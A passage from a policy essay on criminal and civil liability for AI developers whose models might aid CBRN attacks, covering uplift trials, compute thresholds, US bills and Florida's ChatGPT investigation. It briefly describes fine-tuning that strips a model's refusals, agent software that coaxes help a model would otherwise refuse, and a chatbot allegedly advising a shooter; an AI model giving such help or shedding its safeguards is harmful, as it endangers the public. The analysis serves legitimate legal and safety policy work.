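With 200 people in each group, the interval no longer includes zero, so a prosecutor could show that the model helps. But the interval starts at 7 points, and the prosecutor would need about 420 people in each group to be confident that the model helps by at least ten. The smaller trial would still pass the two Amazon tests, which require only that the estimate reach ten points and that the gain differ significantly from zero. A criminal statute should specify whether the prosecutor has to show with confidence that the gain is at least ten points or only meet the Amazon tests.

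Trial size is a more serious problem if the company runs the trial. If the model's true gain is 16 points, a trial with 50 people per group would find a significant result less than half the time. A company that wanted to stay under a threshold based on statistical significance could recruit fewer people, without falsifying anything. "No significant uplift" in a press release can mean either that the model is harmless or that the trial was too small to tell.

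An uplift trial is also weak evidence about any one attacker. Of every 36 people who succeed with the model, about 20 would presumably have succeeded without it, so the chance that a particular attacker needed it is about 44%, too low even for a civil case. A trial can support a rule about a product, but a prosecutor who wants to blame the product for a particular attack needs the attacker's conversation with the model.

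### A baseline that moves

In the last row of the table, the model is unchanged, but search engines and other public tools have improved. People without the model now succeed 32% of the time, so its measured gain has fallen from 16 points to 4. A study would need roughly 2,200 people in each group to prove a gain that small. Under a fixed ten-point threshold, a developer could be breaking the law in January but not in December, even though an attacker who uses the model is exactly as likely to succeed as before.

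The Beam trial shows how a moving baseline can weaken a law. Suppose the law compares each new model with the best one already available, and each raises the success rate by 4 points. After five releases the rate has risen from 20% to 40%, yet every release has stayed well below the ten-point threshold. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry's standards slip in this way. The comparison makes some sense for a company deciding whether its own release adds risk, but a government is trying to limit the total risk.

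A legislature could keep the baseline fixed by comparing every model with what people can do without any AI model, much as SB 53 does when it ignores information available only from other models. The comparison would become artificial over time, because researchers would have to keep their comparison group away from tools that everyone else uses, including search engines that write answers. It could also make a company liable for help that was already widely available from other models before its own came out. For a mass-casualty weapon, that seems acceptable in a regulatory law, but in a criminal law the accused would have a fair complaint.

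Whichever baseline the statute uses, it must specify a date for it. The day of release is the obvious choice, because a developer can test only against the tools available then. But a model's own abilities can grow after release too. The biosecurity review describes how software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on the results can make it more capable, and can lead it to give help it would otherwise refuse. If company A tests only its weights and C later connects them to such software, A's result will no longer be much use, even though it was accurate at the time.

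*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify a study's design, the quantity to be estimated, or even the direction of the effect. A drafter who uses it should specify all three, along with the people, the tools and the date.

### Counting computation instead

Computation is far easier to measure. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, and can count them afterwards without recruiting participants. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would use the same threshold, although Congress Docket notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

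A law that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would now miss some of the world's most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than that, and that some of those had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders, including regulators without access to company records, could be wrong about which models the law covered.

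Small changes can also take a model below the threshold. Company A's training run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens of text instead of 20 trillion, it would have used 9 × 10^25 and fallen outside the law. If the extra 5 trillion tokens were mostly repetitive, the model might have been just as capable without them.

Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but no single number would work for long. The bill by Sanders and Casar would pause work on systems at or above 10^25 operations. If better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need less than 10^25 within four years. A 10^25 cutoff would then miss it too, while still covering many larger models with no dangerous abilities.

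Even so, computation remains useful as a first filter for which models to examine, though it should not be grounds for conviction. A legislature could add other triggers that are just as easy to check, such as a high score on a standard science test or training on specialised biological data, so that efficient models trained with less computation are also examined.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

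A bill introduced on 23 September 2026 would go much further and make a capability itself illegal. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to ban artificial superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill is a rare example of a capability-based proposal with prison penalties, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

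In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, sponsors Sanders and Casar define a banned system in two ways. A system would be banned if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. It would also be banned if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government. People who try to violate or evade the prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

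The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because nobody builds a nuclear weapon unintentionally. A developer who trains a general-purpose model can find out what it can do only by training and testing it. If the law makes it a crime to "develop" a system with a banned ability, the developer has already committed the crime by the time a test detects that ability.

People also can't easily know in advance what the first definition forbids, because it does not specify which humans a system is compared with or how many domains make a broad range. The summary issued on 3 September covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, but by 23 September reporters were describing a ban on systems that exceed it. These versions differ greatly, because a system can match people in many fields long before it clearly beats them. An agency could settle such points by regulation for a licensing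 rule, but a person facing 20 years in prison is entitled to have them settled in the statute.

The bill deals with weapons directly in its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Casar highlighted. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that these characteristics include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan instead described one of them, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for. A statement from Sanders' office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, fits Casar's stricter reading, since it extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities".

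If uplift is a ground for the ban, the reported wording sets no minimum, so a model that saved a chemist an afternoon's work would qualify. The list as reported also leaves out radiological weapons, the only field in which the Amazon study found material uplift. A court could therefore convict the developer of a model that showed no material uplift in chemistry, but acquit the developer of one that showed material uplift in radiological weapons.

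### Capability or conduct

A conduct offence avoids most of these difficulties. If the crime is knowingly giving a person specific help with a mass-casualty weapon, the prosecutor can show the jury the conversation, and a company can tell beforehand what it must not do. Nobody has to run an uplift study with volunteers. The weakness is that the offence applies only once help has been given, and company A had published its weights months before the user asked anything.

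The capability approach applies early enough, but it makes guilt depend on a fact that may be unknown or disputed, so it matters a lot who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Today the developer mostly decides. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, pointed out that there is no agreed method for evaluating CBRN capability, and that the proposal would have a government centre work one out later "in conjunction with the firms being measured". Officials will need the firms' expertise, but they should not let the firms choose the sample size for the evaluations.

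An official certificate would solve much of the fair-notice problem. A government laboratory would test each covered model, and releasing one without a certificate would be a crime. Developers would then know whether they could legally release a model, even if statisticians disputed the trial results. The offence would depend on the developer's conduct, much like the American crime of transferring dangerous biological agents to an unregistered person. Developers would need a way to appeal a refusal, and the tests would have to be quick, or companies would lose months waiting for a laboratory that was short of volunteers.

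A capability threshold could also lead companies to stop testing, as a recklessness standard might. The Amazon team found material uplift, retrained its model and published the result. If developing such a model had been a crime, the company would have been admitting to it by publishing, and its lawyers might well have stopped the study. A law with a capability threshold should therefore protect a developer that finds a dangerous ability before release, reports it promptly and keeps the weights secure.

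### Duties from a threshold, crimes from conduct

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill goes part of the way to a combined design. Passing its 10^26 threshold would put a model into a federal testing programme rather than make it illegal. The Department of Energy would have to set up the programme within 90 days, and companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A developer can know whether it has passed the threshold and whether it has handed over its model without running an uplift trial.

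A weapons law could add a further step. Developers would have to test any model that crossed a computation threshold or met one of the other simple triggers. If the results were poor, they would have to keep the weights private, filter requests and report serious misuse. Prison would be reserved for people who release a model without the required test, falsify the results, or knowingly help an attacker.

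In this arrangement the statistics can favour caution, because a mistaken result leads to a delay and some extra safeguards. The law could require the developer to show that the gain is below ten points, instead of requiring the government to show that it is above. The model would not be cleared in the invented trial with 50 people per group, where the interval reaches 33, or in the last row of the table, where the estimated gain is only 4 points but the interval reaches 13. The developer would need about 480 people in each group to bring the upper end under 10, so a company that wanted to publish would have a strong reason to run a large trial.

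That would be expensive. The Amazon team invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants across four types of weapon. A small developer could not do this alone, and a state might have to run shared trials or accept cheaper tests for models that are plainly weaker than ones it has already cleared. A lack of volunteers could also hold models back. That would be too strict for general scientific ability with no particular link to weapons.

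Company A would have to test its model because the training run exceeded 10^26 operations. If the trial could not rule out a material gain, A could still offer the model through a filtered service it controlled, but publishing the weights would be a crime as soon as it happened. The prosecutor would need to prove only that A published the weights without clearance. B's fine-tuning uses too little computation to reach a compute threshold, so its duty to retest would have to depend on the effect of its changes. C would need filters and a way to act on what they found, and its staff would face prison only if they knowingly left an attacker's account open.

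The arrangement works less well when a model passes its trial. If A's trial was honest and large, and a year later somebody connects the published weights to better software and gets serious help from them, A has committed no offence and can do nothing about the copies. A regulator can order a hosted model to be retested every few months, but only a test before release can prevent dangerous weights from spreading. That test should therefore use the best available software and volunteers with some training, and leave a margin for future improvements.

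## Recklessness, reasonable care or strict liability: three proposals for AI developers

An AI model that passes an honest test may still help someone kill a large number of people. The law then has to settle whether the developer must pay damages and whether to punish anyone at the company. American legislators and campaigners proposed three answers in 2026. An Illinois bill would have protected any developer that was not reckless. Negotiators in the Senate discussed a duty to take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a model bill that would make the developer pay however careful it had been.

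All three proposals are civil or regulatory, and none would imprison a developer for mistakes in building a model. Someone drafting a criminal law can still learn from them, because the arguments about fault are largely the same unless the penalty is prison.

### The Illinois shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them "intentionally or recklessly". The developer must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a report on its test results when the model came out.

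A critical harm means at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage. It must be caused by a CBRN weapon, or by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

A developer that publishes the required documents is not liable for negligence under the bill. If it forgot an obvious test and 150 people died as a result, their families could not sue it for carelessness. The protocol has to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them, and no official has to approve the protocol. A developer could write a weak protocol, follow it faithfully and keep its protection. It could also promise to monitor for misuse, stop monitoring a week after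 launch and still be protected, because the bill only requires it to have followed the protocol "prior to the release".

The alternative routes to protection create an odder problem. A developer with a similar protocol of its own is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)" if it accepts the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or signs an agreement giving a federal agency access for evaluations. Subsection (a) contains the recklessness condition as well as the publishing conditions, so on a literal reading, a reckless developer with a federal agreement could claim the shield. The bill's official synopsis suggests that its sponsor meant the alternatives to satisfy only the publishing conditions, but a defence lawyer would still try the argument.

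Because this law would remove liability rather than impose duties, the minimum of 100 victims also excuses companies from the larger cases instead of the smaller ones. A careless developer could face an ordinary negligence claim if its model helped to injure 99 people, but not if it helped to injure 100. A cap on damages would still let victims recover something, and it would address the best argument for the exemption, which is that a catastrophic claim could bankrupt a company that would survive an ordinary one.

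OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson, quoted in The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, said that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Another OpenAI representative testified against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". That is a fair argument for a uniform rule, but it does not help decide which rule to adopt, since a uniform negligence standard would also end the patchwork.

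Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to Fortune (2026). This slightly overstates the protection the bill offered, because a reckless developer would still have been liable. The policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). As he described it, the poll question was also broader than the bill.

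SB 3444 had a committee deadline of 24 April, according to PPC Land, and appears to have gone no further. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, according to Capitol News Illinois, so they could agree on duties before an accident even though they had disagreed about who pays afterwards.

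### Duties to take care

Reasonable care is the usual standard in accident law, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied it to mass-casualty harm. An earlier version would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. In August 2024 legislators changed this to "reasonable care", a term familiar to lawyers. For a first violation, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, but only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

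Senate negotiators used similar language in September 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that John Thune, the majority leader, was discussing a "duty of care" with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

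Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a version under which the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. This duty differs from a duty to design a product with the goal of preventing a disaster. A company can have that goal and still breach the duty to take reasonable steps by pursuing it incompetently.

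The difference might have disappeared during drafting, but the negotiators had published no text by 14 September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether there would be a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

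A separate Senate draft from March, the Trump America AI Act, would give deployers as well as developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In the running example, that duty would apply to company C, which the September reports do not mention as a target.

In the House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took a more detailed approach in the SAFE AI Act. They released an outline on 19 November and, as Targeted News Service recorded, a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Specific duties like these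 give better notice, because a company can tell more easily whether it has filed an incident report than whether it has been careful. They also become outdated faster, because a list written in 2026 will not include tests invented later.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in December that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer on its own initiative better than it fits weapons assistance. When C's chatbot explains something to a user who later attacks a crowd, the model's only action was to answer the user, and it was the user who acted against third parties. A drafter who wants this liability to cover weapons assistance should extend it to harm that a person causes with the model's help.

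### The strict liability bill

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is the Future of Life Institute's model bill for any American state to adopt. It classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an "abnormally dangerous activity", an old category in accident law whose standard example is blasting with explosives. A company that blasts must pay for the damage it causes even if it did everything properly, on the theory that some of the danger remains however careful people are.

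The model bill covers an event, or a year's worth of events, that kills at least 100 people, substantially injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion in property damage. Its injury threshold is five times the one in Illinois's SB 3444. If the user in the running example injured 200 people and killed nobody, SB 3444 would protect the developer and the model bill would give the victims no new claim.

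Under the bill, only frontier developers are liable, roughly meaning companies that have carried out a training run above a suggested threshold of 10^26 operations and control a frontier model. Company A qualifies, but B does not because its fine-tuning cost a few hundred dollars, and the bill expressly exempts deployers such as C. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims can recover full damages from any of them, and the developers then divide the cost among themselves. Victims can still sue B and C for negligence under ordinary law. But it is strange that if B deliberately removed the model's refusals, it would face a lighter standard than A, which put them in.

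A developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or against its design. This is sensible, since the developer chose to train and release a system whose behaviour it could not fully predict. But the bill covers harm "caused by" a model without defining the phrase, so in a weapons case A would raise the more awkward defence that the attacker acted autonomously and caused the deaths.

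American courts have disagreed about whether a company that stores explosives is strictly liable when a criminal sets them off. In 1903 California's Supreme Court refused to hold a company strictly liable after a murder suspect blew up its powder magazine to avoid arrest. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court imposed strict liability after thieves set off a storage magazine to hide what they had stolen. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short case for the bill, gives help with a bioweapon as its first example of catastrophic harm, so the institute plainly wants the Alaskan result. A sentence in the bill providing that a third party's crime is no defence would secure that result.

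The clause on published weights is also less severe than it looks. It makes a developer liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any deployment or derivative for five years after release. The general clause covers all catastrophic harm, with no foreseeability requirement or time limit. A developer could argue that the specific clause displaces the general one, in which case a company that publishes its weights would face narrower liability than one that keeps them on its own servers. The clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never properly defines.

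Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury. The developer could not force them into arbitration or make its business customers cover its losses. The state's Attorney General could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm was to critical infrastructure. The bill does not require insurance, limit damages or create a compensation fund.

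### Does strict liability make companies more careful?

The argument for strict liability rests on the limits of what courts can check. Under a negligence rule, a company has to be careful about what a judge can check afterwards, such as whether it ran a known test. It has much less reason to worry about decisions that a court would rarely second-guess, such as whether to build the model at all or to release it this year. A strictly liable company pays for the harm whichever decision led to it, so it has to weigh them all.

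Strict liability gives a developer enough reason to take care only if it can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one in 1,000 chance of an attack doing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. A safeguard costing $40 million would halve the risk, preventing $50 million in expected harm, so it would be worth its cost to society. But if the developer is worth $5 billion, it can lose no more than that, and its own expected loss is only $5 million. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer $2.5 million. Under negligence, it would save the full $5 million, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. Negligence therefore gives the developer a slightly stronger incentive, but still far too little to justify spending $40 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is most severe when the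 damage far exceeds what the developer can pay, as it could in the attacks a weapons law is meant to prevent.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this problem in 2024. Courts would award extra damages after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that developers pay for the risk while they still have the money. The model bill cannot work this way because it applies only once 100 people have died or one of its other minimums has been met.

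Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, made a different criticism, arguing that liability after the event is "in certain respects perverse" on its own. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, but a system that acts only through lawsuits gives them mixed incentives to find out. Ramakrishnan concluded that government or neutral experts need the power to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks properly. Strict liability is somewhat better than recklessness here because ignorance is no defence to it, but a memo raising concerns could still help a plaintiff's case.

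### What victims would have to prove

The Future of Life Institute's most persuasive point is that a bereaved family has little chance of showing which of a company's decisions was careless, because the company holds the records of how it designed, trained and tested its model. Companies reply that American plaintiffs can demand documents before trial and hire experts to read them. Large cases do proceed this way, but they take years and a great deal of money.

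But strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. The victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and in a weapons case that may be harder than proving fault. There may be a log of the conversation if the attacker used C's service, but there may be no record if he ran the weights on his own computer and wiped it. Even with a complete log, a court might find that he would probably have managed without the model.

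A legislature could address the evidence problem and still require fault by presuming that a developer was negligent unless it proves otherwise. The developer, which is best placed to produce the records, would then have to do so, and it could still win if it had been careful. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill concerns harm by AI agents, so it may have the same gap for weapons help as the SAFE AI Act.

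### Insurance and money for the victims

Supporters of strict liability often expect insurers to do some of the regulating. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster will want to see test results before selling a policy, and will charge a careless developer more. This works for fires and car accidents, where insurers have millions of past claims to learn from, but nobody has a useful record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks. The losses could also come all at once, from one model used in many places.

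The institute writes in its summary that a single failure could do more damage than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". That supports moving the cost away from victims, but it also implies that A could not buy enough insurance. The bill does not address this shortfall. The families' claim would be unlimited, but in practice they would share whatever was left of a bankrupt company.

Nuclear power offers a more complete model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry as much private insurance as is available, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a common pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise. Critics call this limit a subsidy, and they are partly right, but victims of a nuclear accident could expect to be paid. A similar pool for frontier AI developers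 would be small because there are few of them, and they would dispute their shares, but it would give each developer a reason to care whether its competitors were being reckless.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report from Americans for Responsible Innovation on harm caused by AI agents, recommends looking for ways to combine liability with safe harbours and no-fault compensation. The combination would be useful in weapons cases because a fund could pay victims without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, and the state could then recover the money from any company found negligent.

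The federal proposals would leave victims with different legal options. Rozen reported that the Senate measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, and one aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. Depending on the final wording, that could have blocked a state from adopting the strict liability bill, without necessarily giving the families a federal claim instead. The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum standard, so a state could go further.

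### Innovation and published weights

Opponents of strict liability argue that it would make companies too cautious. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum holds that developers should not be liable for a third party's misuse of their tools, and warns Congress against open-ended liability. A respectable economic argument supports this view. If a model helps find a new drug, most of the benefit goes to patients, and the developer collects only a subscription fee. A company that pays for all the harm but receives a fraction of the benefit will hold back models that would have done more good than harm.

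The reply is that the proposal concerns disasters, which a safe model should not cause, and that governments can better reward useful inventions by funding research than by excusing a company from paying damages for deaths. This seems right for mass-casualty weapons, but it is less convincing for the bill's infrastructure clause, which has no minimum number of victims and could cover a bad software failure at a power company.

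The choice of standard matters most for developers that publish their models' weights. A company that sells access to its model can raise the price to cover the risk and cut off customers who behave suspiciously. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing from the downloads and has no control over them. Strict liability therefore burdens that developer much more than a competitor with an equally capable closed model. Supporters of open models say this amounts to a ban. Supporters of the bill would say that publication carries a real risk, which now falls on people who never agreed to bear it.

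A negligence standard does not avoid this dispute, because a jury would still have to decide whether publishing the weights was reasonable. Strict liability at least does not require a finding that the release was wrongful. The company pays for the damage and may continue to publish weights.

### From damages to prison

That last feature makes strict liability hard to carry over into criminal law. Damages can be the price of a lawful activity. Blasting companies buy insurance, pay for the walls they crack, and keep blasting. A prison sentence means the person did wrong, and no one can buy insurance against it. Under a criminal version of the model bill, an engineer at A could go to prison because of what a stranger did with the weights four years after she worked on them.

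American law allows convictions for some crimes without proof of a guilty mind. Courts call these crimes public welfare offences, and they mostly concern things like impure food and mislabelled medicines. The Supreme Court explained their limits in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette had collected rusty bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan and openly sold them as scrap for $84. He thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that this was no defence to stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It accepted that public welfare offences need not require intent, partly because their penalties were usually small and a conviction did little damage to a person's reputation. But it held that theft, an old and shameful crime, required a guilty mind.

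*Staples v. United States* (1994) is closer to AI because it concerned a dangerous object. Harold Staples owned a rifle altered to fire automatically, and failing to register such a gun carried up to ten years in prison. He said he did not know it could do this. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, because Americans commonly own guns lawfully and because ten years was a harsh penalty for an honest mistake. It distinguished an earlier case about hand grenades, because people who own grenades should expect them to be regulated.

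A frontier model is more like the rifle. Publishing one is an ordinary business activity, and the person who releases it may not know about the dangerous feature. If Congress made it a crime to release a model "capable of" giving serious weapons help, without specifying a mental element, a court would probably require proof that the developer knew of the capability. A model that has failed an official test looks more like the grenade, because the developer then has reason to know it is dangerous.

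*Morissette* and *Staples* concern how courts interpret statutes, though, and Congress can override the presumption with clear words. American courts have even accepted short prison terms in the regulatory cases. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences, for an offence with a one-year maximum, for two executives of an egg company after a salmonella outbreak.

Canada has a firmer rule because its limit is constitutional. A British Columbia law imposed at least seven days in jail for driving with a suspended licence, even if the driver did not know about the suspension. In 1985 the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down, holding that a legislature may not combine prison with what Canadian lawyers call absolute liability, where carefulness is no defence. Prison is still allowed for a middle category of offences, where the accused can avoid conviction by proving due diligence.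 In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the same court allowed a false-advertising offence of this kind with a maximum of five years in prison.

The Canadian position is the safer one to draft for in a treaty with many members. It would affect even the fairly minor offence of publishing weights without official clearance. A developer would need a way to prove that it reasonably believed it had clearance, for example because the agency had sent it the wrong certificate.

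### Failure to prevent

Britain has a corporate offence that falls between negligence and strict liability. Section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any director knew about the bribe, which had usually been the obstacle to convicting companies. The company has a defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent bribery. The only penalty under this section is an unlimited fine.

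The first jury to consider the defence, in 2018, rejected it. Skansen Interiors was a small refurbishment firm whose managing director had paid bribes. Its new management had reported the matter to the police, and the firm argued that a company of about thirty people did not need elaborate rules. It had general policies on honesty but little evidence that it had trained staff in them. The case suggests that a court will want procedures aimed at the particular danger and some proof that people followed them. Parliament created similar offences for tax evasion in 2017 and for fraud in 2023, with a defence of "reasonable" procedures.

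No legislature has passed the following version for weapons, but it shows how the idea might transfer:

> A company commits an offence if a person obtains, from an AI model that the company developed, modified or offered to others, specific help with making a CBRN weapon, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures designed to prevent this.

Like the British defence for suppliers of image generators, this defence would reward testing, because a company that runs no tests cannot prove that its procedures were adequate. The law would also apply whether or not anyone had died, and regardless of the number of victims.

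Section 7's justification and trigger do not transfer as neatly. It seems fair to make a company answer for an employee who pays a bribe because he is acting for its benefit, but a chatbot user planning an attack is a stranger who does the company no good. The weapons law has to rest on the company having created the danger, and some people will feel that dealing with such dangers is a job for a regulator. The trigger is a problem because section 7 depends on somebody having committed bribery. If the weapons version likewise required a guilty user, an undercover officer posing as a terrorist could never trigger it, the same difficulty as with the informant in *Arthur*. The illustrative text avoids this by referring only to a person who obtains help, but it would then cover a safety tester, so it needs an exception for authorised testing.

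"Adequate" is also vague, like the EU's "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against abuse images. The Bribery Act deals with this by requiring the government to publish guidance on suitable procedures. In guidance for AI developers, the government would have to state whether any procedures are adequate once the weights are public, which is what A most wants to know.

### Company A, careful and not so careful

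Suppose the user builds a weapon with help from B's version of A's model and kills 150 people. A's conduct before the release could have taken two forms. In the first, A tested the model, found that it refused dangerous requests, and never tried removing the refusals. In the second, A's testers removed them and reported that the altered model gave serious help with weapons, and the managers published the weights anyway.

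| Standard | A tested and missed the danger | A saw the warning and released anyway |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Protected, if it published the documents and followed its protocol | Probably liable, if a court finds recklessness |
| Reasonable care | Probably liable, since the missing test was cheap and well known | Liable, unless it can justify the release |
| Strict liability bill | Liable, if the victims prove causation | The same |
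| Failure to prevent (illustrative) | Must prove that its procedures were adequate, which looks difficult | Almost certainly guilty |

Under SB 3444, the second version of A would probably lose, but not certainly. Illinois's criminal code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A would argue that the chance of any real attack was tiny and that thousands of researchers benefited from the model. A jury presented with 150 deaths and an internal warning would probably reject that argument. But a one in 10,000 chance of a massacre is not obviously "substantial" in the ordinary sense, so a weapons statute should make clear that the size of the possible harm counts as well as its likelihood.

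Reasonable care is the only civil standard of the three under which the quality of A's tests matters much. Researchers had shown by 2023 that cheap fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals, so failing to test for this in a model released years later looks careless. If A had run that test properly and the danger had appeared only through a technique nobody knew about, A would win under this standard but still lose under the strict liability bill.

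Only the second version offers a decent case for imprisoning individuals. The managers who read the warning and approved the release knew what they were risking, while the testers did their job. A recklessness offence would cover those managers, as would Germany's rule on gross carelessness. In the first version somebody overlooked something, and a fine on the company seems sufficient.

In a third version of the example, A runs no tests, so it would not qualify for the Illinois shield. But under a plain recklessness offence with no publishing duties, it would still be better off than the company that tested and found the danger.

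## Florida's proposal to punish companies whose chatbots aid crimes

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a law that would let prosecutors convict a company whose AI system takes part in a crime. None of the three liability proposals for AI developers would make a company criminally liable because its model helped a killer. The case that prompted Uthmeier's proposal involved ordinary firearms, but his argument would apply equally to a chatbot that helped somebody build a CBRN weapon.

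### The investigation, the lawsuit and the proposal

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged a student, Phoenix Ikner. After reading what they say are his conversations with ChatGPT, they opened a criminal investigation of its maker, OpenAI. Uthmeier announced the investigation on 21 April 2026. He alleged that the chatbot had advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on when and where he would find the most people on campus, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

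OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". It said the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in many public sources, and had not encouraged anything illegal. After learning of the shooting, the company had found an account it believed was the suspect's and told the police about it.

Uthmeier's office demanded OpenAI's policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes, along with lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). These records could help show who at the company knew what. The published list of demands does not include safety-test results, which would be better evidence of what OpenAI should have foreseen. The office later widened the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida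 doctoral students, because the suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

On 1 June the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted" because of the defendants' misrepresentations and their "careless introduction" of ChatGPT. That wording may work in a civil suit, but carelessness does not make someone an accomplice under ordinary criminal law.

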